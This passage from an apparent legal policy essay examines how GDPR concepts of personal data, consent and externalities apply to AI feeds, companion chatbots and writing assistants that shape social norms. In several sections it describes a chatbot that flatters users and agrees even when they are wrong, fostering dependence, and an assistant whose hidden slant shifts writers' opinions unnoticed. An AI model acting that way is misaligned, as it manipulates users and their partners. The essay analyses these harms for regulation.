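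### Control, responsibility or other rights

Lawyers disagree about what data protection is for, and the answer affects which parts are worth copying. One view is that its purpose is to give individuals control. The GDPR's preamble states that people should have control of their personal data, and consent and individual rights are the obvious means. Another view is that its purpose is to make organisations behave responsibly. Article 5 makes the controller responsible for complying with every principle, whether or not any data subject objects. During the negotiations, one amendment would have based the right to data protection on the individual's control, but the European Parliament left it out of its agreed text.

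Both views have a weakness that matters for norm-shaping systems. Under the control view, people must make more decisions than anybody has time for. Under the responsibility view, the company judges, at least at first, what is good for its users, and a company that earns its money from engagement is a poor judge of whether users would be better off engaging less. Legal philosophers have a similar, older dispute about rights. Will theorists hold that having a right means having power over another's duty, including the power to waive it, while interest theorists hold that the duty only has to protect one's interests. The GDPR contains rights of both kinds, since users can permit a particular use of their chats that would otherwise be banned but cannot waive the company's duty to keep those chats secure.

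Both camps assume there is a right to data protection. The German legal scholar Ralf Poscher (2022) considers this a mistake in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection*. Courts treat each use of personal data as an infringement that needs a justification, much as they would treat the use of somebody's land. Poscher writes that when he was vice dean of a law faculty, he asked the university's alumni network for the addresses of the faculty's graduates. The network refused because the graduates had not consented. Under the traditional approach the refusal was correct, even though the request endangered nobody.

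Poscher proposes treating data protection as an early stage in protecting all other rights. Ordinarily, people can complain to a court that the police have broken up their meeting, but not that the police might do so one day. Data protection lets them object earlier, when an official starts a list of who attends. The German census judgment of 1983 fits this reading, because the judges worried that people would stay away from political assemblies. Poscher also points out that the Court of Justice always cites the Charter's right to data protection together with another right, usually privacy.

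Nobody can trace how a trained AI system has combined millions of items of data, so there is little hope of justifying each use separately. Poscher would instead examine how the system behaves where people use it, and which right this behaviour endangers. He would also ignore very small risks. Courts do not order cities to fell healthy trees because a storm might topple one, and he thinks everyone must accept similar risks in digital life.

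The proposal fits awkwardly with the Charter, which lists data protection as a separate right. The Court's citation of two rights together also does not prove that one depends on the other. But Poscher's question suits norm-shaping systems better than the question of who may hold which record. For a slanted writing assistant, Poscher's question leads to freedom of thought and freedom of expression, which are at least relevant. However, Poscher's early protection still begins with the collection or processing of personal data. A legislator who wanted to use this protection against the assistant would have to keep the question but find another trigger.

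### When information counts as personal data

The GDPR's duties apply only to personal data, which under Article 4(1) means information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The law does not cover anonymous information. The eFLINT program has the same threshold. It treats data as personal only if its facts include a data subject for them, and without one it has no collection to check.

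Both parts of the definition were at issue in *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice of the EU recounts in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, intervened at Banco Popular in 2017 and later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte in *pseudonymised* form, meaning that Deloitte could not tell who had written them without additional information. Some of the commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed, and the SRB went to court.

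The Court of Justice held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not have to examine the content, purpose or effect of the comments. It also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because the recipient may be unable to identify anybody. But it found that the duty to inform people arises when the controller collects the data. The SRB knew who had written the comments, so it should have told them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under the parallel regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

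Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the second point applies only if Deloitte can neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify who wrote the comments in other ways, such as by cross-checking them against other information.

Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this rule to the definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus amendments to EU digital laws. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. If that organisation passed the information to someone who had such means, the information would become personal data only for the recipient. The Commission would also have gained the power to set technical criteria.

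The Commission presented this as a clarification of existing case law, but data protection authorities saw it as a reduction in scope. In a joint opinion quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also thought the Commission should not decide which pseudonymised data fall outside the law.

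The member states rejected the new definition. The Council, in which their governments sit, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the GDPR's present wording and adds rules on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. As of December 2026, the amendments to the GDPR are still a proposal, so the old definition still applies.

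Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the test of what a particular organisation can actually do has been deleted from the article and now survives only in a recital, which is not binding. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the deletion in its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) but fears that the same recital will encourage companies to treat pseudonymised data as exempt. Both were commenting on earlier drafts. The recital in the Council's June draft departs from the Commission's text on an important point by treating data as personal for the sender as well as the recipient when they reach someone who can identify the people concerned.

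This could matter for a social media feed. Suppose a platform replaces the names in its click records with codes and sends the records to an outside laboratory, which trains a ranking model on them and cannot identify anyone. Under the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, the records may already not count as personal data for the laboratory. If the laboratory then passes them to an advertising firm that can match the codes to people, the firm but not the laboratory would be handling personal data under the Commission's text. Under the Council's June draft, both would be. The platform would have duties under every version, because it can identify its users.

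### The "law of everything"

Some scholars worry instead that the definition is already too wide. In *The Law of Everything* (2018), the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova argued that nearly all information would soon be personal data. The Court of Justice had accepted in a 2017 case about an examination script that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. One of Purtova's examples is the weather on Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, where a project gathered data from the surroundings to anticipate aggressive behaviour. A temperature reading is not about anyone, but it arguably relates to the people in the street once somebody uses it to predict and influence how they behave, and with enough other data they may be identifiable.

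Purtova thought this would make the law unworkable. The GDPR attaches many demanding duties to personal data, and if everything is personal data, nobody can perform those duties and no authority can enforce them. She proposed that the law stop using personal data as the test for when it applies and instead provide remedies for the harms that information causes to individuals or the public.

The Court has since held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same comments may be personal data for one organisation and not for another, which makes it somewhat less likely that everything will count as personal data. But it also held that opinions always relate to their authors, which makes social media content more likely to count, because it consists largely of opinions.

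Hildebrandt rejects a harms-based approach. Her main argument is that a company can violate someone's fundamental rights without harming them, so the person need not prove harm. A law based on harm would depend on measuring future harm, which is very difficult in a complex society, and any measure that becomes a target soon stops being a good measure. It would also tempt governments into social engineering, with nudges that treat people as puppets. In her slides, she first describes enforcement as the GDPR's only problem, then adds compliance, because it often brings in compliance software.

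Hildebrandt seems right about measurement in the case of norm-shaping systems. Researchers have barely begun to measure how feeds and chatbots affect perceived norms, so requiring proof of harm could delay legal protection for a long time. Her answer to Purtova's problem of quantity is less convincing, because stricter enforcement of a law that covers everything would give the authorities even more work. Even a claim that needs no proof of harm must rest on a violated right, and the GDPR contains no right against a change in one's idea of what is normal. Hildebrandt calls the GDPR a first bulwark, whose rules on data minimisation and purpose limitation may prevent some of the havoc that AI causes, and looks to other EU laws for the rest.

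### The threshold in the three test cases

The GDPR clearly covers the engagement-ranked feed, because its ranking relies on users' behaviour and the posts express their authors' opinions. Even a feed that used no data about its readers and showed everybody the same posts would process the authors' data. But it could give a false picture of other people, because a few hostile users who post far more often than the rest would dominate it without any profiling. The platform could obey every rule about its readers' data without correcting that picture.

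The GDPR applies even more extensively to the companion chatbot, since some of its records, such as those on users' health or sex lives, fall under stricter rules. Personal data also help the chatbot influence users. If it has a record of last month's quarrel, it can probably flatter a user more persuasively, so limits on stored data might weaken its influence. They would not end it, since Cheng and colleagues found an effect after a single conversation.

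The writing assistant is the clearest example of the gap. Its provider may well process personal data, because a draft can identify its writer and the training text probably contained names. But the assistant can suggest the same slanted sentence to every user without profiling any of them. Removing the personal data would protect the writers' privacy but would not reduce the assistant's influence.

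Before the writer accepts it, the suggested sentence expresses no person's thinking. Under *EDPS v SRB*, once the writer accepts it and signs the essay, it presumably counts as the writer's opinion and therefore as the writer's personal data.

A lawyer who follows Purtova's reasoning might reply that the sentence relates to the writer from the beginning because of its effect on them. Even if a court agreed, the resulting duties would be poorly suited to the problem. The writer could ask for a copy of the suggestions and have the log deleted, but the next writer would receive the same sentence. The provider could also avoid the argument by selling a program that ran on the writer's laptop and sent nothing back. The provider would then process no personal data when people used the program, but the suggestions would be just as slanted.

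## Consent: the rules, the record and the attempt to apply them to influence

Most people know the GDPR from cookie banners, but the duty to ask for consent to cookies comes from an older law, the ePrivacy Directive. It generally requires a website to get consent before storing information on a visitor's device or reading information from it. The GDPR defines what counts as consent, both for cookies and for other uses of personal data, such as a chatbot provider choosing ads based on what a user has told it about a divorce.

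### What makes consent valid

Under Article 4(11), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the controller must also be able to prove that the person consented and must make consent easy to withdraw. A controller that fails any of these requirements needs another legal basis for processing the data.

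The Court of Justice interpreted the requirement that consent be *unambiguous* in *Planet49* (2019). A German company had run an online lottery whose entry form had a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies that tracked the entrant for advertising. The Court held that this was not consent, because nobody can tell whether a person who leaves the tick in place has agreed or has simply not read the text. It also held that the cookie rule applies whether or not the information is personal data, since the rule protects people's devices from intrusion. EU law therefore already has a consent rule that, unlike the GDPR's, does not depend on personal data, but a slanted AI suggestion in someone's draft can hardly be called an intrusion into their device.

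*Specific* consent covers a stated purpose, so the chatbot provider cannot use a single button for both advertising and model training. *Informed* consent requires the user to know at least who will use the data and why. In *Orange Romania* (2020), a telephone company had kept copies of customers' identity documents. It relied on a contract clause recording their agreement, but its own sales staff had ticked the box. The Court held that the information must let people "determine easily the consequences" of consenting, according to *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) by BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations.

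Whether consent is *freely given* depends largely on what happens to people who refuse. Under Article 7(4), judges must look closely at any service that a company offers only to people who agree to processing the service doesn't need. In 2026 the data protection authority of Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU, fined the electronics chain Elkjøp 20 million kroner (€1.8 million) for forced consent in its loyalty club. Hanff (2026) reports in *I told them forced consent was unlawful* having warned the company five years earlier.

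Two further rules matter for companion chatbots. Under Article 8, an online service that relies on consent needs a parent's agreement if the user is under 16, though member states may lower that age to as low as 13. The provider must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent has agreed. Article 9 bans processing data on health, sex life, political opinions, religion and a few other matters unless an exception applies. For a commercial chatbot the obvious exception is *explicit* consent, which a user could give by ticking a box beside a sentence that names the sensitive data and the purpose.

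### Consent or pay

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice considered whether users can freely consent to data processing by a dominant company. The German competition authority had forbidden Meta to combine data from Facebook with data from its other services and from outside websites without users' consent. The Court held that users can give valid consent, but that the company's dominance counts against finding that consent was free, and the company must prove that it was. Users must be able to refuse processing that the service does not need without giving up the service, so the company must offer them an equivalent alternative without that processing, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

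Meta based a business model on the remark about the fee. From November 2023, Facebook and Instagram users in the EU could either accept personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription for a version without ads. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, responded in April 2024 with an opinion that large platforms will in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if they offer only these two options. It advised them to consider also offering a free version without behavioural advertising, which could still carry ads matched to the page the user is viewing.

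The fine came under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places special duties on the largest platforms. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that these platforms need consent to combine personal data between services, and must give those who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative. The Commission found that Meta's choice between consenting and paying did not provide such an alternative, and in April 2025 it fined the company €200 million (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). That July, Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision (Gupta, 2025, *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'*).

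Meta added a "less personalised ads" option in November 2024 and revised it in 2025. In December 2025 it committed to offering users a choice between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less data for more limited personalised advertising. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes this as the first such choice on Meta's social networks.

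BEUC went through the resulting screens in January 2026. The first screen still asks users to choose between paying and seeing ads. Only those who choose ads reach the second question, about how much of their data Meta may use for them. The less personalised option interrupts browsing with ad breaks, which BEUC argues have nothing to do with having less data. Meta has removed a screen between the two questions that told users they were "all set", and that probably kept many people from seeing the second one. But BEUC believes the new version carries over the old default of full personalisation.

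BEUC has filed complaints against Meta over this model but has no figures on what users chose. PPC Land's *Meta's consent for ads model still falls short says EU consumer body* notes that Meta's compliance report of March 2026 gives a contrasting account. The order of the screens is not in dispute, however. It matters because a company can meet a demand for a third option and still put it where few people will find it.

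### What people do with consent banners

The best-known measurement of consent banners, *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), is now dated. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues collected 680 banners, built by the five most popular suppliers, from the 10,000 most visited websites in the United Kingdom. They checked whether consent was an explicit act, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether all optional boxes were left unticked. Only 11.8% of the banners met all three of these minimum conditions. The researchers also had 40 people browse with different banner designs. Removing the refuse button from the first screen raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

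Later studies have examined whether websites respect users' choices about consent. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula et al., 2024) used a program to operate the cookie notices on 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, about 65% probably collected the visitor's data after a refusal. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla et al., 2025) examined withdrawal on 200 leading websites. About a fifth required more effort to withdraw consent than to give it, and more than half left the cookies in place after users withdrew consent.

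The legal scholar Daniel Solove had already argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that well-made notices would not be enough. He described two sets of obstacles. Some come from human psychology: people rarely read notices, often misunderstand them, and answer differently depending on how the question is put. Even a patient, rational reader would face the others. There are too many organisations to deal with one at a time. Pieces of data that look harmless can reveal something sensitive in combination, and nobody knows at the moment of consent what a company will combine them with. The benefit of consenting is also immediate, while the harm may come years later from many small disclosures together. The dilemma is that the obvious remedy, letting the law decide for people, takes away the choice that consent was supposed to protect.

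Max Schrems, who leads the Austrian privacy group noyb, blames the advertising industry instead. He argues that websites must ask for consent only because they want to track people, which they could choose not to do. According to noyb, between 3% and 10% of people want to be tracked, depending on the study, but misleading designs get up to 90% to consent. Noyb does not name the studies, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues confirms that a missing button can increase consent considerably.

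The evidence on banners supports noyb, because most of the failures that researchers have counted are breaches of the rules, and stricter enforcement could remove them. Enforcement would not remove Solove's second set of obstacles, since a person who freely accepts tracking on a fair banner still can't foresee what the data will reveal when combined. People who don't understand a tracking request can safely refuse it and still read the website, but refusing a system's influence may mean giving up the system.

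### The Digital Omnibus on cookies and AI training

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have reduced the number of consent requests in two ways. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that a new Article 88a of the GDPR would exempt more uses of cookies from consent, including measuring a website's own audience and keeping a service secure. For other uses, Article 88b would let people consent, refuse or object by automated means, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. They could set their preference once, for example in the browser, and websites would have to respect it. If someone refused, a website could not repeat the request for at least six months.

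The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor backed the plan's aim in a joint opinion, which EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* summarises. Others objected to the power it would give browser makers. Polish diplomats warned of a "competitive advantage for the largest technology entities", according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*. This is a reasonable worry, though Google, which makes the most widely used browser, also lobbied against the signal. noyb reports that Google predicted the collapse of online advertising, and replies that users could still have given consent to particular websites. News publishers would have been exempt and could have kept asking for consent.

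The Council rejected the browser signal in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026. It would keep the ePrivacy rules and remove some banners, mainly by lengthening the list of uses that need no consent. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the list includes measuring ads chosen to fit the page and limiting how often a visitor sees the same one. After a refusal, a website would have to wait four months before asking again. Germany wanted three, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. With a four-month wait, someone who regularly visits 50 websites and refuses tracking on all of them could still face about 150 requests a year, compared with a single setting under the Commission's plan.

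The Commission's Article 88c, part of the Omnibus, would let companies rely on legitimate interests instead of consent when they use personal data to develop and operate AI. The EDPB and the Supervisor thought the article unnecessary because the EDPB had already accepted this legal basis in some cases. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that, if legislators keep the article, the two authorities want it to refer to the usual test for legitimate interests, including necessity and the weighing of people's rights.

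Member states disagreed too. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to including a rule for one technology in a law meant to be technology-neutral. The Council kept the provision and added a reference to the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR.

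In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the result "digital expropriation". It objects that the provision would cover people who have never used an AI product, as well as chats and posts from decades ago, and that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful. It also points out, correctly, that the right to object would apply even if the new article didn't mention it. That right is limited, because Article 21 lets a company continue if it can show compelling grounds. "Automatically" probably goes too far, because the legal basis is still Article 6 with its balancing test, although a law that names AI training as a legitimate interest would presumably tilt that test in companies' favor.

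The right to object is also poorly suited to regulating influence. A person can use it to keep their posts out of a writing assistant's training text, but one person's posts have almost no effect on the slant of the assistant's suggestions.

The Parliament's position on the proposal is due in February 2027, and its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants what she calls a real deregulation agenda. In early October 2026 they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

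### Three drafts of a consent to influence

Suppose that a law required providers to obtain consent, by the GDPR's standard, before their systems influenced what users think is normal. An honest request from the engagement-ranked feed might read:

> We put the posts you are most likely to click, share or answer at the top. This shows you more from political activists and less from news organisations than a chronological feed would. It may change your political views and your idea of how other people behave. We do not know by how much, or in which direction. Do you agree?

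The first sentence is specific enough for the GDPR, which requires a specific purpose but does not require the controller to predict the effect on somebody's mind. The last two sentences are the problem, because the experiments on X and on Facebook and Instagram had different results, and neither can be used to predict the effect on a particular user next year, after the platform has changed its ranking again.

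Uncertainty alone does not make consent invalid. People can consent to a drug trial even though its purpose is to find out what the drug does. But a trial has a fixed dose and an end date, doctors measure the outcome, and in many trials an independent committee can stop it. A platform could copy some of this for its feed by regularly asking a sample of users what they believe about other people and publishing the results. A new user would then at least be agreeing to a known range of effects.

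The user would also need an alternative. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) adds that platforms should present the options equally, should not nudge users towards the profiled feed, and should stop collecting data to profile users while the non-profiled feed is active. These would be good rules for consent to ranking, but they do less to help users refuse influence, because a feed without profiling still gives the most space to whoever posts most, like the ten hostile users in the earlier example.

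Withdrawing consent has a similar weakness. An off switch restores the old ranking, but the accounts users followed because of the algorithm stay in their feeds, as happened on X. The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act also includes an off switch.

The writing assistant's request could be shorter:

> On school testing, our suggestions favour one side. They may move your opinion that way even if you reject them, and you will probably not notice. Do you agree?

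This is the best informed of the three requests, because the autocomplete experiments support every sentence of it. But warnings did not reduce the shift in those experiments, so the user would be informed and still influenced just as much.

Disclosure can also weaken the influence it describes. If a feed displayed the notice "a tenth of our users wrote half of what you have just read", it might correct readers' idea of how common hostility is, and so cancel part of the influence for which the platform was seeking consent. Users have much left to consent to only if the disclosure leaves the influence intact, and then their only protection is to refuse in advance.

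Being able to refuse in advance can still be useful. A patient under anaesthetic cannot act on what the surgeon has explained, but the consent is valid because the patient could weigh the operation beforehand. However, the surgeon knows which operation is planned, while an assistant's provider may not know about a slant that comes from the training text. The assistant may also lean one way on school testing, another on fracking and not at all on most subjects. Users are less likely to read a more specific consent request, and a complete list of topics and directions would be unreadable. A general warning that "our suggestions may be biased" would be true of every assistant and would not help anyone decide.

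Writers can withdraw by turning the assistant off. Their published essays will remain, and so, at least for a while, may the opinions.

The companion chatbot has the most awkward request to make:

> This chatbot will often agree with you and praise you, even when other people would think you were wrong. You may come to expect the same from friends and partners. You may also find it hard to stop using the chatbot. Do you agree to this?

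Here, telling users about the influence could change its effect. Praise is less comforting when it comes with a notice that the program praises everyone, so the provider would prefer to show the notice once, at sign-up, and let the user forget it. Many users would prefer that too, just as filmgoers don't want to be reminded that the actors are acting. But a forgotten notice does little to inform a decision the user makes eight months later.

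It is also hard to find a good time to ask for consent. A new user has not yet experienced the chatbot's influence and can only guess what it will be like. After some months the user knows, but by then the chatbot has already influenced them, as even a single flattering conversation can do. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Having a child, for example, changes what the parents care about, so they can't fully judge the choice by their earlier preferences, and afterwards they judge it by preferences that the choice produced.

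Under the GDPR's preamble, consent is not free if the person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. A lonely user who leaves an AI companion loses a confidant, which is a detriment even if leaving takes one click. The provider can delete the chats, but that won't restore the patience the user once had with a partner who sometimes disagrees.

### The case for consent

These difficulties are hard to accept as decisive because the alternative is also troubling. Without consent, an authority must decide which influence is acceptable, and to do that it needs a view on which social norms are good. Consent lets users decide for themselves. A shy person may use a companion chatbot to practise disagreeing with people. Someone who has given up gambling may want a feed full of people who don't bet. A campaigner may pick a writing assistant because it argues for the campaign's side. All three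 want to change or to have their views confirmed, and it would be hard to justify overriding their choices in the name of autonomy. Solove's dilemma applies more strongly here than it does to data, because users are deciding what kind of person they want to become.

Solove later proposed a compromise. *Murky Consent* (2024) accepts that most consent in privacy law is partly a fiction, and so would give it only limited effect. Consent would permit some uses of data, but the company would still have a duty of loyalty and a duty to avoid unreasonable risks. A law on AI that shapes social norms could take the same approach, so that agreeing to use a companion chatbot would not mean agreeing to whatever the provider later found profitable.

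The three willing users also chose the direction of the influence before it began, and they can check from time to time whether it is doing what they wanted. The three draft requests lack these conditions. Under them, consent to influence can be specific and informed, and withdrawing it can at least stop a process that the user understands. An engagement-ranked feed does not meet the conditions because the platform chooses the goal, and an assistant with an undisclosed slant does not meet them either. Even the campaigner's consent, which is about as good as such consent could be, covers only the campaigner's own drafting, not the people who read the result.

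## Effects on people who did not consent

A norm consists of what people expect of one another, so nobody can agree to change it for themselves alone. Suppose a couple has a norm that whoever shouted apologises first, and one of them uses a chatbot that always takes the user's side. After months with the chatbot, the user no longer expects this of themselves. The norm has then changed for the partner too, who did not agree to anything, even if the user's consent met every legal condition.

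In Hohfeld's terms, a user's consent changes the duties that the provider owes the user, but it cannot cancel a duty that the provider owes the user's partner. The provider might not owe the partner any duty, however, because people have no general right that others keep their present expectations. Novelists, preachers and new neighbours often change norms without asking permission. The user's consent therefore does not justify the effect on the partner, but this does not make the effect wrong. To show that it is wrong, a critic needs a further reason, such as that the change leaves people worse off by their own standards.

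### A thousand people who all agree

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, everyone can use a ranked feed that is worth €5 a year to each user. Each person's use also makes the town's norms of argument slightly worse, which costs every other resident €0.01 a year. The table shows one resident's yearly result.

| The resident | Nobody else uses the feed | All 999 others use it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the feed | +€5.00 | −€4.99 |
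| Refuses | €0 | −€9.99 |

Agreeing makes a resident €5 better off whatever the others do, so everyone agrees. Each resident then loses 999 × €0.01 = €9.99 because the others agreed, and ends up €4.99 worse off than if the town had never had the feed. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players. A resident who refuses on principle does worst, losing the full €9.99. Better information would not help, because the residents could study the table and still agree.

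If *n* people each gain *b* and cost every other person *c*, each ends up with *b* − (*n* − 1)*c*. With the same figures (*b* = €5, *c* = €0.01), each person in a village of 300 would gain €2.01 overall, and a group of 501 would break even. The formula does not suit a city of a million, where each person meets only a small share of the others.

The euro amounts are invented, and researchers have not measured anything like them. The example assumes that each new user does the same damage. If the norm instead collapses when the 400th person joins, those who join before or after do no harm. The example also assumes that everyone gains and loses equally. If the whole yearly cost of €9,990 fell on 100 residents, each of them would bear about €100, and the other 900 would benefit from agreeing. Bits & Bäume's *What Your Data Discloses About Others* (2023) warns that better-off groups may similarly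 agree to share data in ways that benefit them and put other people at risk.

The result reverses if the norm improves, and leaving the decision to individuals produces too little influence. Suppose that a writing assistant makes messages more courteous, that using it costs each person €5 in fees and effort, and that each person's use is worth €0.01 to each of the others. Each of the 1,000 people would be €4.99 better off if they all used it, but nobody has a reason to start.

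Some evidence suggests that AI can benefit the people who use it while harming a wider group. Georgetown Law's *Generative AI’s Other Environmental Problem* describes a study in which short stories written with AI were individually more creative than unaided ones, but less varied as a group. In the later autocomplete experiments, published in 2026, assisted essays also leaned the same way. Readers may infer from the reduced variety that most people think alike, although less variety is not in itself a worse norm.

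### When some people's data reveal the rest

Economists call a cost that a transaction imposes on outsiders an externality, and they have studied such costs in the market for data. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues model a platform that buys data from users who resemble one another. Suppose Ana would want €10 to reveal her tastes. If Ben, who is much like her, sells his data first, the platform can guess nine-tenths of what it wanted to know about Ana. She may then accept €1 for the rest because she has little left to protect, not because she cares little about privacy. In the model, these low prices lead people to share too much, competition between platforms does not solve the problem, and under some conditions closing the market would leave people better off.

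Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan reach a related result in *The Economics of Social Data* (2022), which models a data broker that buys information from consumers and sells it to firms. Because each consumer's data help predict the others' behaviour, the broker can buy the data cheaply. It may also choose to remove names, since it can still sell information about the group. The externality can therefore persist even when data are anonymous and so fall outside the GDPR.

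Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called the underlying problem the "tyranny of the minority" in a 2014 essay on big data and consent. If a few people disclose both a sensitive trait and some ordinary habits, a company can infer the trait in everyone else who has those habits. People who have not consented can therefore no longer keep the trait private by staying silent.

In the town, as in these models, each person decides without considering the harm to others. The harm is different, though, because Ana loses control over facts about herself, while the residents lose a norm. Acemoglu and colleagues propose an intermediary that would transform users' data before the platform receives them, so that one person's data reveal less about another. This could help Ana, but it would not help the town if the feed simply gave the most space to whoever posted most.

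### Whose interests count

Stronger rights for the people who supply data may do nothing for other people whom the data affect. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, imagines a company that trains a program to recognise gang tattoos. Adam, who regrets his time in a gang, uploads pictures of his tattoo to help identify other members. The company uses the pictures with his consent and as he wished. The police then use the program to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

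Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company *vertical* and the relation between Adam and Ben *horizontal*. The horizontal relation connects two populations, the people who supplied pictures and the people on whom the police use the program. Ben's interest is the same whether the pictures came from Adam or somebody else. Viljoen argues that data law regulates the vertical relation and largely neglects the horizontal one, although companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another.

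For this reason she rejects the comparison between data externalities and pollution. A factory owner would gladly get rid of the smoke, but a data company earns its money from the horizontal relations. The comparison fits norms better. If a platform could keep its users' attention without their hostility, it probably would. It is less clear that the provider of a companion chatbot would give up the chatbot's constant agreement, which may be what users like about it.

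Viljoen's theory fits the supermarket sign about oat milk well, because cardholders supplied the data and the sign affected a customer without a card. The slanted writing assistant is a poor fit for the theory, since it can influence readers without classifying them or using anyone's current data.

A theory based on harm can account for effects on people who did not consent. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm. If a face recognition system discriminates against a person of colour, that person suffers *individual* harm. *Collective* harm is the sum of the harms to everyone the system treats this way. *Societal* harm is a setback to an interest everybody shares, here the interest in living in a society that treats people equally, and it extends to people the system never scans.

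Smuha also explains why lawsuits by individuals may fail to address societal harm. People often do not know about a harm or cannot prove its cause, which she calls the *knowledge gap* problem. They may also find the harm too small to sue over (the *threshold* problem) or accept the practice because they benefit from it (the *egocentrism* problem). The residents of the imaginary town face the last two problems, since a cent is too little to sue over and they all want the €5.

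By Smuha's definitions, however, the town's loss is collective, because it is the sum of the residents' losses. It would become societal if, say, public meetings grew so abusive that the town could no longer govern itself. The couple with the chatbot fall outside the societal category because only two people share their norm, and one of them has consented.

### Notice and choice for a whole society

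Smuha uses environmental law as a model because it protects an interest that people share. In the EU, anyone may request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason. Members of the public may comment on projects that affect the environment, and they have some rights to challenge decisions in court. A European agency publishes independent data on the state of the environment. Smuha proposes similar rights and public monitoring for AI, along with prior assessments of its effects on society. These would resemble the systemic-risk assessments that the Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms.

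She concedes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, and suggests breaking such interests down into measurable parts. Norms may be easier to measure, because an agency could survey residents' expectations every year. To find out whether the feed had caused a change, the agency would need a comparison, such as a town that received the feed later.

The legal scholar Przemysław Pałka (2020), in *Data Management Law for the 2020s*, starts from the principle that one person's consent, however well informed, cannot justify harm to others. He would therefore change who is told about data use and who decides on it. He proposes a *societal notice*, in which companies would tell the public exactly which data they use, for what, and with which partners. The notice could not use vague words like "may" and "including". It could run to hundreds of pages, because journalists,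 campaigners and authorities could search it with software.

Such a notice could usefully include a full list of a writing assistant's slants, even though that list would be unreadable as a consent request. A researcher could compare it with last year's list and test whether it is accurate.

Pałka wants *societal choices* to replace individual consent as the source of the rules. Legislators would decide issue by issue, after public debate, which harms are acceptable. They might allow personalised prices for clothes but not for medicines, or tolerate more manipulation in shopping than in elections. He compares this with road traffic, which societies permit although they know roughly how many people it will kill. He acknowledges that the GDPR has some rules individuals cannot waive, but objects that it does not settle which purposes society should accept.

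Societal choice has a weakness when it concerns norms, because the system has already influenced the voters. If the feed has wrongly persuaded residents that most of their neighbours enjoy insults, they may vote to keep the feed out of respect for that supposed majority. Publishing the yearly survey before the vote would help correct the mistake. It would not help if residents had actually come to enjoy insults, which would raise Paul's problem of transformative choices for a whole town.

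### Groups in the GDPR and the AI Act

Writers on *group privacy* ask whether the law should protect groups as such, including groups that exist only because an algorithm sorted people into them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has argued that a group can have a right to privacy that is more than the sum of its members' rights.

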